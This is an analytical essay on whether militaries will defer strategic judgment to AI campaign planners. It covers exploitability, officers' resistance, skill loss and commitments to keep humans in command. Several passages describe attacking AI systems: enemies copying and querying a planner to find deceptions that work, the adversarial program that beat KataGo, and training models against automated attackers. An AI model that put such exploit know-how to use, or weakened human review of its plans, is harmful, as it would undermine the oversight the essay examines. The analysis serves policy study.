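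In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) call a similar problem "algorithmic monoculture". They argue that commanders who rely on AI systems with common designs lose the variety of thinking that helps people recognise deception and surprise.

This could also be a problem within one military. Suppose ten corps commanders each have a 10 per cent chance of falling for a deception. If their judgments are independent, the chance that all ten fall for it is one in ten billion. If they all follow one planner with the same 10 per cent chance of falling for it, all ten corps fail together one time in ten. The average loss is one corps either way, but only the shared planner creates a serious risk of losing the whole army. Real commanders share doctrine and training, so their mistakes aren't fully independent, but they are likely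 to differ more than those of ten copies of one program.

### Are human commanders any safer?

An enemy can also exploit people. Ryan and Singer write that an effective way to deceive people is to get them to deceive themselves, and they cite a NATO doctrine principle that reinforcing a belief is easier than changing it. Between the world wars, Royal Navy officers who favoured battleships disregarded all the evidence about what aircraft might do to ships, without any enemy encouraging them. In December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped speakers behind Russian lines near the village of Lyptsi. The speakers played recorded voices to suggest soldiers where there were none, and robotic vehicles then attacked somewhere the Russians didn't expect.

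An AI planner might be better than a tired staff at noticing that one report contradicts three hundred others. It is an open question whether the planner would be more exploitable than the officers it replaced. The main reason to think it would be is that an enemy can copy a planner and query it to find a deception that works, and the same deception may then work on every headquarters that uses that planner.

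Randomisation would make a planner harder to predict, but it has drawbacks when the options aren't equally good. If the southern axis is mostly swamp, a planner that guards it half the time wastes troops. It would have to guard the south just often enough to keep the enemy unsure, and those odds depend on estimates that may be wrong. Officers would also find it harder to review a plan that was partly chosen at random. Most importantly, randomisation doesn't remove blind spots. KataGo lost because it misjudged a type of position, and choosing at random among misjudged moves would not have fixed that.

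A military could also have a second model check the first. This works only if the two have different weaknesses, and results from Go programs cast doubt on that for models built in similar ways. A human reviewer's weaknesses are more reliably different from a model's. Amateurs who have no chance against KataGo can avoid the trap that defeats it, so an officer doesn't need to plan better than an AI to catch some of its worst mistakes. The experiments on human-AI teams would not have measured this benefit, because their tasks involved no adversary.

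An officer who reviews the AI planner's recommendations needs time, practice and a source of information other than the planner. A reviewer who sees only the false reports the planner saw will probably approve its bad plan, even without automation bias. Sending an aircraft to look at a suspicious formation may be more useful than spending another hour reading the AI's reasons.

AI can help both the deceiver and the side trying to detect the deception. In a 2023 book, RAND researcher Edward Geist argued that AI may make military deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine" (quoted in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*). In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, a review of the book, Karadeniz (2025) explains that such machines would be whole systems of deception that combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and tricks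 against radar. Geist thinks total awareness of the battlefield will remain unattainable because it is difficult to reason under uncertainty.

Geist also worked on Burdette's RAND report, which predicts that better deception will help offset AI's growing ability to find forces. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, the report recommends that the United States invest in AI tools to deceive its adversaries' AI-enabled sensors. If American forces take that advice, a rival's planner will receive false reports designed to fool systems like it.

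### Would the danger slow the race?

In the payoff model, an exploitable planner raises *e*, the harm a deferring state does to itself. With the original numbers, *e* would have to rise from 2 to more than 5 before a state would keep human judgment even if its rival had deferred. Exploitability could also lower *b*, the loss from facing a rival that has deferred, because a state has much less to fear from a planner it knows how to beat. But these changes affect a government's choice only if it knows about the weakness before a war and can't easily repair it.

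Years of public use didn't reveal KataGo's flaw, which the researchers found by training a program to look for it. A military may likewise not learn of its planner's flaws just by using it. A defence ministry could run the same kind of search on its own planner, using the best simulation it had. It would have an advantage over its enemy because it could test the real planner with the real data. But rewards for quick adoption, like those in Hegseth's memo, discourage such a search.

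It is also unclear whether a ministry could repair the flaws it found. Even if it could, an enemy might find ones it had missed. Suppose a planner has 20 serious flaws, of which the ministry finds and fixes 15 and an enemy independently finds 5. If every flaw is equally easy to find, the chance that the ministry has fixed all five of the enemy's is about 19 per cent. That chance is higher if both sides tend to find the same obvious flaws first, and the ministry's position is worse if its repairs create new flaws.

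Language models may be easier to repair than Go programs. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that repeatedly training language models against an automated attacker steadily improved their resistance to malicious instructions in tests not used in training. But KataGo also looked secure against its original adversary until researchers trained a new one, so a harder test would be to pit the improved models against an attacker that adapts to the repairs. If leaders mistook a partial repair for a complete one, it could even speed up the race, as the engineers' improvement does in the payoff model.

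A government that already knew of a flaw in its rival's planner could try to slow the race by revealing it. But the rival could probably then defend against that particular attack fairly easily, as KataGo's developer did, and the government would have given up a wartime advantage. It would usually do better to keep quiet and hope that its rival went on deferring. The rival would then discover the weakness during a war, too late to decide against deferring.

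## Will officers resist handing over strategic judgment?

A government that wants its military to defer to an AI planner needs the cooperation of the officers whose work the planner would take over. These officers help run the planner's trials and decide in practice whether staff question its output. If they see strategic judgment as the core of their profession, they may withhold that cooperation even when a rival military is adopting an AI planner.

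### What officers think they are for

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the standard account of the military profession, the political scientist Samuel Huntington defined the officer's special skill as the "management of violence", a phrase he took from Harold Lasswell. Many people in an army shoot, cook or repair engines, but officers direct the organisation that uses force. Huntington ranked officers by the size and complexity of what they could direct. A squad leader barely counted as a professional, while someone who could run a combined land, sea and air operation ranked at the top. Unlike an AI that repaired engines, one that planned campaigns would take over the profession's most prestigious work.

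Huntington also proposed a bargain in which officers stay out of politics and politicians leave them free to decide how to fight. An officer who believes in that bargain may think a minister breaks it by imposing an AI planner. Still, Huntington expected officers to obey lawful orders, so they could argue against the planner but would have to use it if the minister insisted.

In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), the sociologist Morris Janowitz described how officers' professional identity had changed as war became more technical. Military managers had gained influence relative to heroic leaders, though the services still celebrated heroes. If officers learned to admire colleagues for running supply systems well, their successors could learn to admire skill in running an AI planner.

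Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) explains why officers might at first fight to keep this work. Abbott argued that professions compete for control of tasks, and divided professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. For a military staff, these are roughly reading the situation, working out what to do, and issuing orders. Inference protects a profession best, because outsiders can't easily copy reasoning that follows no fixed routine. Armies have weakened this protection by turning planning into a sequence of written steps. Abbott also described compromises in which a profession keeps control by supervising a subordinate group, as doctors did with nurses. Officers would probably seek the same arrangement with AI, with the software drafting plans and the officers choosing between them.

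Officers who think machines cannot plan often appeal to *coup d'oeil*, or "glance", a quality that the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz thought great commanders had. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat quote him describing it as the "rapid discovery of a truth" that ordinary minds miss or find only after long reflection. They describe it as the ability to recognise the decisive point and the moment to act when reports are incomplete, contradictory or deliberately false.

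Jonathon Riley, a retired British lieutenant-general who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, makes a similar case in CHACR's *Ares & Athena #27* (2024). He calls generalship an art because the general faces an opponent who is trying to ruin the plan. He would let AI do a staff's calculations, but not decide what is deception or make moral and legal judgments. He thinks replacing people in command would mark "the end of generalship as we have understood it".

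*Coup d'oeil* is hard to test because historians usually attribute it to generals who won. Riley himself says a wise general has the staff check an intuition against time, space and resources, and wargame it against the enemy. A staff could check an AI's proposal the same way. Clausewitz's definition would also fit some of the AlphaGo moves that surprised professional Go players. The idea explains why officers might resist, but it doesn't show they would be right to.

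### Gunners, sailors and pilots

Navies and air forces have resisted new machines before. The historian Elting Morison told the best-known story in *Men, Machines, and Modern Times* (1966). In 1899 five American warships each fired for five minutes at an old hulk about 1,600 yards away, and together they hit it twice, both times in the sails. A British captain, Percy Scott, had meanwhile worked out how to keep a gun continuously on target as the ship rolled. William Sims, a junior American officer, learned the method from Scott and sent Washington 13 reports about it in two years.

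The navy's ordnance officials first ignored the reports, then declared the method impossible after testing it on solid ground, where the gun crew got no help from the motion of a ship. Sims wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who put him in charge of target practice in 1902. A few years later a single gunner hit a target 15 times in one minute at the same range. Morison thought the officials had identified themselves with equipment they had built and with a settled way of life. They lost quickly because a civilian superior overruled them and the hits were easy to count.

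Resistance lasted much longer in another of Morison's cases. In 1868 the USS *Wampanoag*, a steamship, proved faster than any other warship, and a board of naval officers condemned her the next year. One of the board's complaints was that life on a steamer would not train good sailors, which was true given what the board meant by a good sailor. The United States had no serious naval rival at the time, so the navy could safely go on preferring sail.

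American pilots influenced how the military adopted drones but did not prevent their adoption. The Air Force at first insisted on trained pilots for its larger drones, while the Army let enlisted soldiers operate similar ones. In 2008 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, complained that getting more drones to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had been "like pulling teeth". Drone work remained low in status for years. In 2013 the Pentagon created a medal for drone and cyber operators that ranked above the Bronze Star, but withdrew it two months later after veterans objected. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald argue in *The Hand Behind Unmanned* that the beliefs and identities of the armed services helped determine which unmanned systems the United States built.

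Pilots' pride was only part of the reason for distrust of drones. According to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* (2024), an earlier survey by Schneider and Macdonald found that troops who work with aircraft from the ground preferred crewed aircraft when soldiers were under fire. These troops had no flying careers to protect. Drone operators, however, disputed the findings.

Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) argues that a peacetime military adopts a new way of fighting when respected senior officers create a promotion path for the junior officers who practise it, a process that can take a generation. Admiral William Moffett created such a path for American naval aviators in the 1920s, helped by a 1926 law that reserved command of aircraft carriers for aviators. The navy then changed only as fast as those aviators rose through the ranks.

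AI planners already have powerful civilian backing in the United States, where Hegseth's rules tie future funding to use. Their value is harder to measure than accuracy in gunnery, where hits on a target can be counted, so sceptical officers can dispute it for longer than ordnance officials could dispute the value of Sims's gunnery methods. Officers who supervise AI planners also do not yet have a separate career path. If the historical pattern holds, officers could delay an AI planner and insist on a formal role in its decisions, but they would probably not keep it out if a determined minister wanted it.

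### What officers say about AI

Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, has run the most relevant experiments. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko 2023) reports his October 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. He randomly assigned each officer to one of five groups. Four groups read scenarios in which AI made either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth, the baseline, read a scenario that specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight.

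Officers trusted AI least when it made strategic decisions under machine oversight. Their trust was 18.8 per cent lower than the baseline group's, and their support for adopting it was 18.3 per cent lower. Trust was still 10.5 per cent below the baseline when people oversaw the strategic AI, although the statistical evidence for this smaller fall was weaker. These results fit Huntington's account, since the officers objected most to AI in the work he placed at the top of their profession.

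Officers' objections may not concern the decisions AI will influence most. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss the argument that machines are much more likely to make strategic decisions than to decide whether to kill a particular person.

Lushenko also found that officers could support AI they didn't trust. The gap between support and trust was clearest for tactical AI under machine oversight, which they supported more than any of the other three uses. He suggests that they may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare that conflict with their preferences. An officer who privately doubts an AI planner may therefore still support buying it, so distrust alone would do little to slow adoption.

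A second experiment, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), tested what would change officers' trust. Nearly 100 officers at the same colleges each rated nine scenarios in which the US Army used a new AI technology in a large war against an equal opponent. Nine features of the technology and its results varied at random. The table gives the main effects on trust, measured from 0 to 1.

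| Change in the scenario | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Highest instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with people | −0.09 |
| Most instead of fewest civilian casualties | −0.31 |
| A different country also using the technology | No clear effect |

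The officers disliked full autonomy, but precision mattered about as much. If the effects add up, officers would trust a fully autonomous system of the highest precision 0.02 more than a moderately precise one that people help to control. That difference is negligible, which suggests that better performance could offset much of their objection to full autonomy. It would offset less of the objection to AI that carries out strikes, because full autonomy reduced trust further when the purpose was lethal.

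In the last row of the table, officers trusted the technology no more when China or Russia also had it, which seems to contradict premise 4. One respondent worried that China might have developed countermeasures. But the other users in the scenarios were China, Russia, France, Turkey, Israel and Saudi Arabia, so Lushenko compared rivals with friendly countries, not with a world in which no other country had the technology. He also asked about trust, and a state might copy a rival's AI without trusting it. In the 2023 experiment, officers who believed that foreign adoption compelled the United States to follow trusted AI more. This is only a correlation, and enthusiasm for AI may have led officers to that belief.

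The second experiment is also less about strategy than its title suggests. Its scenarios described technology for jobs such as strikes, relaying messages and gathering intelligence. Lushenko argues that the same considerations probably shape trust at every level of war, but the 2023 experiment is better evidence about strategic judgment because it directly varied the level of war. Both surveys predate most of today's AI planners.

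Finnish officers talked about rivals much more readily. In *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course between 2023 and 2025, typically with 10 to 15 years' service. One of the students' main arguments for military AI was that Russia already uses it. By autumn 2025 most responses favoured using AI as widely as possible, and some officers wrote that limiting it to routine work would only give the enemy the advantage. Turunen and Keinonen conclude that a small nation "cannot afford moral superiority".

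This fits Resende-Santos's theory that the most threatened states copy soonest, since Finland has a long border with Russia and the United States has no comparable neighbour. The test is imperfect because the Finnish survey had no comparison group and its respondents were told to assume that other NATO members had approved similar systems.

Many of the Finns still wrote that humans must have the last word, especially over lethal force, though some could imagine AI giving orders when there was practically no alternative. Turunen and Keinonen summarise this as keeping a human *on* the loop, but an officer could insist on that and still defer to nearly everything the AI planned.

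### A party that doubts its officers

China's governing party has less reason to respect officers' claims to special judgment. For years Chinese military media have repeated a slogan, the "five incapables", that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. These are roughly the tasks an AI planner would do. The Georgetown researchers found a similar distrust behind the PLA's requests for decision aids. Officers who have watched Xi's purges are also poorly placed to defend their professional role.

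Following the AI might also be safer for officers personally. An officer who rejects its plan and loses has to justify that decision, while one who accepts the plan and loses can point to an approved system. This incentive exists in every military but is stronger where mistakes can lead to a criminal investigation.

The PLA belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, whose demand for political control works against handing strategic judgment to AI. Each major unit has a political officer beside its commander and a party committee that makes important decisions collectively. An AI planner whose reasoning the committee can't follow would weaken the committee's control as well as the commander's. The party also can't discipline a program or question it about its loyalty. The PLA newspaper often states that commanders make the final decision, which may reflect this concern about control as much as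 respect for commanders' skill.

An AI planner that answered to Beijing might let the leadership give detailed plans to distant units without relying on generals it distrusts. Soviet leaders made a comparable choice with Perimeter, their semi-automatic nuclear retaliation system, but Perimeter had no role in setting aims. Beijing may object to an AI planner that could change a campaign's aims, because such a planner would compete with the party leadership's authority.

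### How the skill disappears

Professional pride protects the role of human judgment only while officers still have good judgment. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that *coup d'oeil*, the ability to grasp a military situation quickly, develops through education, experience and repeated practice, so officers who accept an AI's answers lose the chance to develop it. Filler cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who thinks moral judgment can also deteriorate without practice.

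No study has measured planning skill in staffs that rely on AI, but studies of other professions suggest it could decline. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' manual control was still fairly good, but they had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Campaign planning consists almost entirely of thinking that an AI could similarly take over.

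Skill can also fade quickly in experts. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 per cent a few months afterwards. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall.

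Militaries can revive a lost skill if they notice the loss in time. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellites seemed to have made it obsolete, and resumed in 2015 because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. The method was still in textbooks. But Jon Macaskill, a retired Navy SEAL commander, told Military Times that much of what his generation learned in combat, such as how quickly a situation can deteriorate, can't be learned from a manual. He said that when people with that experience retire, the military loses their judgment.

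Suppose staff officers serve for 25 years and need 15 years' experience before they review campaign plans. If new officers stop learning to plan without AI today, every reviewer for the next 15 years will still have learned to do so. The share who never learned will then rise steadily, reaching 100 per cent 25 years from now. A ministry could watch its senior officers for more than a decade and see no problem beyond some rustiness. If it then resumed the training, it would need another 15 years to produce a new reviewer. "Can one state credibly promise to keep humans in command?" covers bills meant to protect such skills.

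Younger officers may also stop seeing the change as a loss. In November 2023 Lushenko extended his second experiment to nearly 500 American officer cadets at civilian universities. The cadets trusted AI more than their future commanders did, Modern War Institute reports, and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission.

The West Point cadets whom Kahn and colleagues tested were more careful. Those who found AI exciting outnumbered those who didn't by 79.5 percentage points, compared with 61.6 points among young civilians. Yet slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while civilians clearly tended to agree. Timing may explain part of this difference, since the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. In the aircraft test, the cadets changed their answers about as often on advice from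 AI (6.5 per cent) as from a human analyst (6.1 per cent). They don't seem to have felt that a machine's advice threatened their position, though identifying aircraft is far from the most senior work officers do.

Military colleges will influence which attitude lasts. Lacey has argued that they should fully embrace AI in the classroom. An article in War on the Rocks replies that the approach some academics advocate won't prepare students for the future, and calls for a middle way. Balis and O'Neill, in *Trust in AI*, want the British armed forces to rethink training and career management so that new concepts of command can develop. They contrast the genius of a lone "kingfisher" leader with leadership more like a flock of starlings.

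Officers could give up their strategic judgment and still keep their pride. Writing the vast pre-war order that Lacey imagines would demand great expertise, and the officers who wrote it might feel more important than any staff officer does now. A general who signs an AI's plans also keeps the rank, responsibility and ceremony of command. Officers' professional identity is therefore likely to make them resist the fourth step on the scale, where no person approves the plan, much more strongly than the third, where approval is only a formality.

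### Who pays for the resistance?

Critics of the military profession would say that all of this protects careers at the expense of soldiers and civilians. Filler wants commanders to keep responsibility for their decisions, but he partly agrees. He argues that a commander who chooses a slower or less discriminating human process when a rigorously constrained AI could reduce harm "does not preserve moral innocence by abstention." People can die because of that choice too, as 290 did when the USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner.

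Filler's argument depends on the AI being better, and nobody has yet shown that it is better at campaign planning. Until someone does, an officer who asks for harder tests may save more lives than one who accepts the planner out of modesty. But the ordnance officials who claimed to have tested Sims's method chose a test it couldn't pass, and modern staffs could do the same by judging an AI planner only on the tasks they enjoy most.

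In Lushenko's second experiment, one officer wanted more than 95 per cent accuracy before trusting a strike system that left no human to hold accountable. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." The second officer's mind was closed, but the first had set a professional standard that engineers can try to meet. Even the first officer, however, would struggle to say what the 95 per cent should measure for a campaign plan.

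## Can one state credibly promise to keep humans in command?

A determined minister can overrule officers who object to an AI planner. A government might restrain itself more firmly by publicly promising, without waiting for a treaty, that people will keep judging its campaign plans however good AI becomes. The promise would slow a race only if the government would keep it even while losing a war, rivals believed it would, and that belief changed what they did.

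### When belief would change a rival's plans

Some rivals would keep their generals in charge if they trusted the other side to do the same. In the payoff model's assurance game, such a rival defers to AI if it thinks the chance that the other side will do so is above 25 per cent, so a promise that lowered its estimate from 30 to 20 per cent would be enough to hold it back. Other rivals want an advantage, and they would take a sincere promise as a sign that the advantage would last. A promise would also do little about domestic motives for deferring to AI, such as Chinese leaders' distrust of their own officers.

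A government that can't tell whether its rival is acting from fear or ambition has to gamble. With the model's original numbers, a state that keeps human judgment while its rival defers gets −11, and each gets −8 if both defer. Let *r* be the probability that the rival acts from fear and would hold back if reassured. If both would otherwise defer, keeping the promise has an expected result of −11(1 − *r*), which beats −8 when *r* is above about 27 per cent. If defeat is twice as bad, *r* has to be above about 58 per cent. A state that could survive defeat can therefore keep the promise on fairly weak evidence that its rival is afraid, but one that expects to be conquered needs strong evidence.

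The government could limit its loss by promising restraint only as long as its rival holds back. It would then need a way to tell when the rival had stopped doing so, and a suspicious rival might see the condition as an excuse to break the promise later.

### Keeping the promise in a losing war

Germany made a promise of restraint during the First World War and broke it when the war went badly. In May 1916, after one of its submarines torpedoed the passenger ferry *Sussex*, it assured the United States that it would stop sinking merchant ships without warning. It made this conditional on the Americans getting Britain to respect the law of the sea too. By the end of the year Germany was short of food, and the head of its naval staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, had calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. Germany resumed unrestricted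 attacks in February 1917. The United States entered the war in April, and Britain did not make peace within the five months.

A government that is losing may get similar advice about its AI planner. Somebody will have figures showing that the officers' reviews add two hours to every cycle and that the army would be winning without them. The figures may be as wrong as Holtzendorff's, but a desperate leader has little reason to wait to check them.

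Governments sometimes keep such restraints even when they are losing. Germany had nerve agents in the Second World War but never used them on the battlefield, apparently in part because it wrongly believed the Allies had them too. Fear of retaliation would do much less to keep humans in command. An enemy might not notice that a headquarters had stopped reviewing its AI's plans, and if it did, its most obvious reply would be to stop reviewing its own AI's plans. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep a pledge of human control even over nuclear weapons. They think automated decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

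In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a side can gain by giving up its own freedom to choose. An army that burns the bridge behind it can credibly threaten to stand and fight, because it can't retreat. A state that owns an AI planner can't bind itself in this way to keep humans in command, because its staff could stop checking the AI's plans the same day it made the promise. It could much more easily prove that it is stuck deferring to the AI, because a ministry that stops training planners may need 15 years to produce a new reviewer.

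### Costly signals

A state that secretly meant to defer would make the same promise as an honest one, so words alone should not persuade a rival. Schelling pointed out that a company benefits from being open to lawsuits, because nobody would lend to a company that was free to break its contracts. In "Signaling Foreign Policy Interests" (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for governments to make their commitments credible. Leaders can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they go back on a commitment, for example by making it so publicly that voters would punish a retreat. They can also sink costs by doing something that is expensive at the outset whatever happens afterwards, such as mobilising troops.

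The payoff model suggests that tying hands would work better here. Compare an honest state, which keeps human judgment if its rival does, with an opportunist that sees no danger to itself in deferring to AI (*e* = 0) and so always defers. Assume the rival keeps human judgment if it believes the promise and defers if it doesn't.

- The honest state gets 0 if its rival believes it and −8 otherwise, so it would pay up to 8 for that belief.
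- The opportunist, deferring in secret, gets 1 if its rival believes it and −6 otherwise, so it would pay up to 7.

A sunk cost would separate them only if it fell between 7 and 8, and no government could judge it that precisely. But the opportunist gains only 1 by breaking a promise its rival believes, so any certain penalty greater than 1 would make it keep even a promise it made in bad faith.

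The difficulty is making the penalty certain. If outsiders would catch only one breach in twenty, the penalty would have to exceed 20, nearly twice the loss from facing a deferring rival alone. Fearon also found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but he modeled threats in a crisis, where everybody can see whether a leader backs down. Historians have doubts about the argument even in crises. Marc Trachtenberg, who disputed the idea that leaders lost control to military timetables in 1914, later examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that fear of a domestic audience had decided any of them.

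*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown's CSET, applies four kinds of costly signal to AI. The last column of the table adds a hypothetical example of each for military planning.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | CSET's examples | A version for command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | When it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models | A law that requires an independent human assessment of every campaign plan |
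| Sunk | At the outset | Licensing rules, large test facilities | A new college for human planners |
| Instalment | Repeatedly, in the future | Sustained verification, tools that account for the use of AI chips | A yearly exercise, open to observers, in which staffs plan without AI |
| Reducible | At the outset, but it may recover the cost | More interpretable models, different design principles | Planning software that makes its assumptions easy to check |

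The yearly exercise looks the most promising, because an honest state gets more out of it than an opportunist does. The honest state needs officers who can review a plan, so the benefits of the training largely offset the burden. A state that intends to defer gets only a reserve of planners in case its AI fails. That difference would make it easier to set a burden that the honest state will accept and the opportunist won't.

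CSET warns that signals can be noisy and that officials may misread them if they lack the context to judge a technology. It also describes a tension between transparency and security. That tension would be acute in a headquarters, because foreign observers who watched officers challenge an AI planner's recommendations would learn both how carefully the officers checked them and where the planner tended to go wrong.

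### What a rival can see

A state's promise to keep humans in command is hard for rivals to verify. They can watch an army withdraw its tanks from a border and would see them return, but they may not notice if an overnight change of settings lets an AI planner issue orders without approval. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, argues that it is hard to tell why another state is developing and deploying general-purpose models, because they serve both civilian and military users. Even a general's signature on a plan doesn't show how long the general spent reviewing it.

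Governments also have reasons to overstate or understate how much they automate. A government might exaggerate its automation to frighten an enemy or to please a legislature that wants results. The same government might understate it to reassure allies or to conceal an advantage until war begins. Foreign analysts therefore have to discount both boasts of machine speed and claims of human control, without knowing by how much.

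Such an analyst would have found American statements in 2026 hard to reconcile. In June, when the Pentagon launched Agent Network, an official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions." The same day, Bloomberg reported, in an article NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. A new chapter describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of war and adversaries' advances in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

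The official's statement doesn't strictly contradict the chapter, because the official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future. The chapter also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. But a rival wants to know what American forces would do in a war, and an internal document is probably better evidence of that than a press statement. Journalists found the change within about two months, which also suggests that the chance of detection in a democracy is well above zero.

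### What governments have promised

The main existing commitments hardly touch campaign planning.

| Commitment | Would it cover an AI campaign planner? | What would undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | No, only weapon systems | A new directive |
| French, British and American nuclear statement (2022) | Only for nuclear decisions | A change of policy in any of the three capitals |
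| US statement of policy on AI and nuclear use (defence act for 2025) | Only for nuclear decisions | A new act of Congress |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Possibly | Not law by late November 2026 |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness (WARP) Act | Indirectly, by studying officers' skills | Not law by late November 2026 |

Scharre's team wrote Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons that deputy defence secretary Ash Carter issued in 2012. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The directive excludes cyber capabilities and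 any autonomous system that isn't a weapon, so an AI that assigned every aircraft in a campaign would need no approval under it.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) points out that "appropriate" has never had a clear definition. The vagueness has a practical justification, because a crew facing an incoming missile can't exercise the judgment expected of a staff with a week to plan. But it also makes a breach very hard to prove, which weakens the directive as a binding commitment.

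Changing the directive takes only an order. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the secretary of war to update it within 90 days and review it every year. Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise human judgment. The deadline fell in early September, but no revised directive seems to have been made public. Annual reviews are sensible for software that changes every month, but a rival can also infer from them that no version of the rule is meant to last.

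The U.S. Congress has made secret exceptions a little harder. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the defence act for 2026, requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about any waiver within 30 days and to give its reason and expected duration. The secretary can put details in a classified annex, so foreign governments may learn very little. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through the directive's reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

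Trump's memorandum requires commanders to "remain responsible and accountable" for seeing that AI respects the law and civil liberties. It also requires AI to be controllable, which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A commander could meet both requirements by approving every plan unread and accepting the blame afterwards. The memorandum ends with the usual clause that it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so in Schelling's terms the government has kept its freedom to break its word.

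### Nuclear pledges

Promises about nuclear weapons are more definite. In a document for the 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, Britain and the United States promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) say that a later American statement with China echoes this promise, but that statement mentions only the decision itself. The difference matters because a president who personally orders a launch in response to an AI's false warning still controls the decision, even though no human controlled the information behind it.

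National policies also call for human control of nuclear weapons. Britain said in 2022 that it would keep human political control of its nuclear weapons however it used AI, and under a French decree only the president can order the use of France's. In the defence act for 2025, the US Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. But SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) finds limited clarity about national positions and the meaning of terms such as "human control" and "human in the loop".

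These nuclear pledges are probably easier to believe than a promise about campaign planning, since leaders have strong reasons of their own to keep nuclear decisions for themselves. Kennedy's advisers wanted to take back authority from generals, and Soviet leaders refused to give it away. Campaign planning involves thousands of decisions that presidents have always left to others. A leader who gives them to an AI loses no personal power and may feel better informed.

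Executive policy on nuclear control can still disappear quickly. Guidance that accompanied Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security barred agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decisions. Trump's memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance" in a single sentence. The 2025 law does not depend on that guidance, and nothing suggests the administration wants AI to launch missiles, but a rival that had relied on Biden's wording would have had no warning of the change.

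### Senator Kelly's bills

Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, introduced two bills in June 2026 that come closer to the problem of command. According to his office's *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*, the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act would apply to the Pentagon's "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as to autonomous weapons. It defines ultimate human responsibility as ensuring that commanders and operators can understand, supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force. A planner like Thunderforge might be covered, although one could argue that drafting a plan isn't a "use of force". Commanders could also have the ability to intervene and never use it.

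The bill would create a database of failures and near misses, modelled on aviation reporting. It would include problems between people and machines, as well as strikes that departed from the commander's intent. If Congress or journalists could learn its contents, breaches would be easier to detect, so a smaller penalty would deter them.

The second bill, the WARP Act, would make the Pentagon assess how AI affects military skills, identify the jobs that require people to keep those skills, and work out how to preserve independent judgment when AI is unavailable or compromised. Tom Cotton, its Republican co-sponsor, says that American advantage will depend on using AI "as much as possible" and on adapting when it fails. Officers trained under the bill might still defer to AI when it works and take over only when it fails. But the training would preserve the skill that reviewers need, and a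 foreign government could see some of the money and time spent on it.

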